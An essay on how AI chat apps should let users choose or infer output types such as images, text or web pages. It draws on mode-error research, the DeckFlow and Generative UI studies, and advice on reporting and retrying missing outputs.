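Controls that look the same can work very differently. Dartmouth's *Image Tool*, a guide to the college's own chat service, explains that users enable a tool but the model decides whether to use it, though users can still ask for it explicitly. Mistral's menu probably works similarly, because several tools can be on at once and something still has to choose among them. A "Create image" button might instead force every request to produce a picture.

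A user who mistakes a setting that allows images for one that requires them may type the bare bake-sale message, get text and conclude that image generation is broken. A label such as "Allow images" or "Always make an image" would make the difference clear.

### When a setting stays on

Suppose the parent turns on a setting that forces images, gets a good poster, and then types "A thank-you note for the volunteers". They want a few sentences to paste into an email, but the app makes a picture of a card. This is a *mode error*. A *mode* is a state of a system that changes what the user's actions do, and a mode error happens when someone acts as if the system were in a different mode.

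Mode errors are much older than chat assistants. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, studied them with a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the same keys either type letters or move the cursor, depending on the mode. In their first experiment, 12 experienced vi users and 12 people who had never used it inserted words throughout a document. Every few seconds, another computer interrupted them with a small task, so they had to remember which mode the editor was in when they came back.

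The participants changed modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed. In half of the conditions, the whole screen turned dark pink in typing mode. Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect, accounting for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, compared with 4% to 5% for the screen colour. The pedal, but not the screen colour, also helped people return to editing faster after an interruption.

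The second experiment tested whether the pedal worked because people used their feet or because they had to keep holding it down. Fifteen experienced users tried the keys, the original pedal and a pedal that switched modes with a single press. The original pedal produced the fewest errors. By the stricter of two ways of counting, the single-press pedal was no better than the keys. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people make fewer errors when they actively maintain a mode than when the system maintains it for them.

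Experience didn't solve the problem. The experts in the first experiment made slightly more errors than the novices, though the difference could have been chance. Many experts also pressed the escape key when they didn't need to, to make sure they were in the right mode. People who don't trust an assistant's settings might similarly add "as text, not an image" to every message.

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to chat apps, where people type more slowly than in a timed editing test and wouldn't want to hold down a pedal to request an image. But the experiments suggest that a small highlighted icon does little to protect users from a setting they left on twenty minutes earlier. An app could put the reminder where the user has to act, for instance by changing the send button from "Send" to "Make image".

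An app could also turn the setting off after each message. This would annoy someone making ten posters in a row, but forgetting to turn the setting on usually does less harm than forgetting to turn it off. If the setting is off, the assistant guesses which type of output the user wants, and it may be right. If the setting is left on by mistake, the assistant makes an unwanted picture, which may take minutes and count towards a daily limit. Leaving a permission on is safer than leaving a forced output type on, because the model can still answer in text.

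An assistant can also make the equivalent of a mode error, by treating discussion as an instruction to edit. In *Canvas again*, a user complained that ChatGPT sometimes edited the document while they were only discussing a possible change. The user wanted better edit controls, confirmation options and undo.

### DeckFlow

In *DeckFlow*, Croisdale, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that gives people much more control than a chat window. Users arrange cards containing text, images or sound on a large canvas and connect them. They can start with a rough goal, which DeckFlow splits into labelled parts. For "Chinese style landscape, with traditional pavilion, soft and diffuse light", it fills in labels such as style, subject and lighting. It may also add an empty label, such as "natural features", to show the user that something is missing without interrupting them with a question.

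DeckFlow then writes three versions of the prompt and makes three outputs from each, so the user can compare nine images at once. The user can feed any of them back in as an example. For the bake-sale poster, a parent could keep one picture for its colours and another for its layout.

In the first study, 16 students compared DeckFlow with ChatFlow, a ChatGPT-like interface that used the same image model. They spent up to 10 minutes on each task. Some tasks were to recreate a given picture, and others were more open, such as making a picture for their dining room. Participants preferred DeckFlow for the open tasks, but there was no clear favourite for recreating a picture. One participant said the variety of images was a disadvantage when looking for something very specific.

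In the second study, seven more students used DeckFlow to make text, images and sound. One of the three possible tasks, very similar to the bake sale, was to advertise a chess club event with an image, poster text and a short audio clip.

Text made up 89.5% of the inputs that participants connected to the output-generating cards, but only 16.8% of the outputs. Images made up 61% of the outputs. Participants mostly described what they wanted in words, then looked at images to judge whether they had got it. One explained that unsatisfactory images still helped because "I know what I don't want". Participants seem to have paid less attention to text outputs. Half of the 12 final texts stopped mid-sentence because the model reached its length limit.

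Some people also carried over habits from chat, typing instructions such as "More images like this" into spaces meant for short labels. Eight of the 23 participants across the two studies had trouble writing labels. An interface with many controls therefore replaces some of the difficulty of writing a prompt with that of learning the controls, though several participants said this got easier with practice.

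All the participants were between 18 and 25 and came from a computer science and engineering mailing list, so they may have found the interface easier than most parents would. The two studies also don't show whether people prefer to choose an output type themselves, because participants were asked only for images in the first and were told which types to produce in the second. They do support showing people several candidates when they don't yet know what they want, and one at a time when they do.

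### The case for letting the system choose

People come to an assistant with a purpose, such as getting families to a bake sale, and they shouldn't have to translate it into a company's product names. The same name can also mean different things in different products. Mistral calls its ordinary chat interface "Work", while in ChatGPT "Work" is the alternative to ordinary chat. Someone who learns one product's menu may have to start again with the next, but a request like "I need something to put on the school noticeboard" makes sense in any of them.

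A menu also limits people to outputs they can name. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that builds a custom web page in response to any prompt. When someone asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals (shapes that repeat at smaller and smaller scales), the system made a page with sliders for building fractals step by step and a calculator for their dimension. Few people would have thought to ask for such a page, and no reasonable menu could list it.

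The researchers took 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where the public compares AI models, and excluded eight. For the rest, human raters preferred the custom page to an ordinary formatted chat reply 82.8% of the time, and the chat reply 13.9% of the time. On a separate set of prompts that asked for information, they preferred the custom page 90.5% of the time. They preferred pages made by human web developers to the system's pages in 50% of comparisons, and the system's pages in 35.3%.

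The researchers prepared the pages in advance, so the raters didn't have to wait. In practice, a page often takes a minute or two to generate, though users can start on a partly finished page in about half that time. Someone who only wants to know when the shops close would probably choose the chat reply. The system also made a web page for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could tell when a page was unnecessary. The experiment is good evidence that people often prefer a richer output to the default, but weaker evidence that a system can choose the right type of output.

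Newer models make this approach more practical. For the LMArena prompts, 29% of the pages generated with Gemini 2.0 Flash had output errors, but none of those generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 did. Leviathan and colleagues note that errors can still occur occasionally.

Commercial products have also started to choose the output format for users. In December 2025 ChatGPT began to adapt its layout automatically for tasks such as emails and blog posts, as Gülen (2025) reported in *ChatGPT evolves into an office suite with new formatting blocks*. Writing blocks and GPT-6's mixed layouts also leave much of the choice to ChatGPT.

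### The case for a visible control

A good control does the same thing every time. Someone who pressed "Create image" last week can press it again and expect an image, even if the company has since updated the model. Automatic choices are harder to predict. OpenAI previously suggested that ChatGPT's canvas editor would typically open for content longer than 10 lines, but it could also open whenever an editor seemed useful, so users couldn't predict exactly when it would appear.

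A control also lets people decide which outputs are worth their time and usage allowance. Image generation in ChatGPT may take a few minutes, and Mistral limits the number of images per day. An assistant that guesses wrongly uses up the user's time and allowance without their consent. OpenAI's advice to start in Chat and move to Work when a task needs it also leaves the decision to the user, who knows better than the model how much a polished result is worth to them.

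A system that chooses the output type automatically needs to let people override its choice, even if it usually chooses well. In *Feature request*, a forum user asked for a way to disable writing blocks and get plain text, because the blocks made ChatGPT increasingly slow in their browser. A rater comparing two finished pages could easily miss this problem, since it got worse over a long conversation. This is only one complaint, so it doesn't show that most people want plain text.

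The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Inference makes most sense when the user has no particular output type in mind or doesn't know what is possible, and controls when they know exactly what they want. An app can support both by following the user's choice if they make one and guessing otherwise. It should show its guess before starting anything slow, for example with a removable "Image" label beside the message. The parent then learns what the assistant can make without searching a menu, and can correct the guess with one tap.

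A control also lets the app detect when an image is missing, because pressing "Create image" shows that the parent wants one. If the model chooses the output type itself, a text-only reply may be a failure or what the parent wanted.

### When the expected output is missing

When an output fails, the app should tell the parent which one is missing, why (if the cause is known), and what they can do next. "Something went wrong" tells them none of this. The app should also keep anything that did arrive, since wording for a poster is still useful on its own. DeckFlow gives more information by showing whether each card is in a waiting, loading, error or success state. When a card reaches the error state, a small bubble explains what happened.

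The right message depends on the cause, and so does the decision to try again:

| Likely cause | What the app could tell the parent | Whether to retry |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the request | "Here is some wording, but no image was made." | Once, with the image tool forced |
| The image tool is off | "Image generation is off. Turn it on to make this poster." | After the parent turns it on |
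| A safety rule blocked the image | "A safety rule blocked this image. Try it without the photo." | Only if the request changes |
| The image service failed | "The image service isn't responding. Your request is saved." | A few times, with longer waits |
| Unknown | "No image arrived, and the cause isn't clear." | Once |

The last row matters because systems often return no image and no clear explanation, as Gemini's codes show. If the app gives a made-up reason, the parent may reword a request that was already clear.

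To check for a missing image automatically, the app must first record that the output should include one. It then looks for the image, which OpenAI's image tool returns in an item called `image_generation_call`, and confirms that it opens. The app could also check a PDF's page count or whether a spreadsheet has the expected columns.

If the output is missing, the program checks for a refusal or an error before trying again. Repeating the request may be enough after a temporary fault, but after a misreading it makes more sense to change something, such as forcing the image tool. The program should stop after a fixed number of attempts, because each one may cost money. If the request involves an action, such as emailing the poster to the volunteers, the program should check whether the original attempt worked before retrying, because the volunteers may otherwise get two copies.

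Some faults call for repairing the output rather than generating it again. Leviathan and colleagues run small programs on each finished web page to correct common problems, and others to report errors and analyse the page. A poster app could similarly convert the file when the model returns the right design as an image instead of a PDF.

Automatic retries are riskier when the app has to guess whether the user wanted an image. Most text replies are what the user wanted, so even a checker with a low error rate could trigger many unwanted images. The app should retry automatically only when the user has clearly asked for an image. In other cases, it can put a "Make an image" button under the text, which the user can easily ignore.

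An image file can pass all these checks and still give the wrong day for the bake sale, so the app would also have to read the words in the picture and compare them with the request, or ask the parent to check them before printing.
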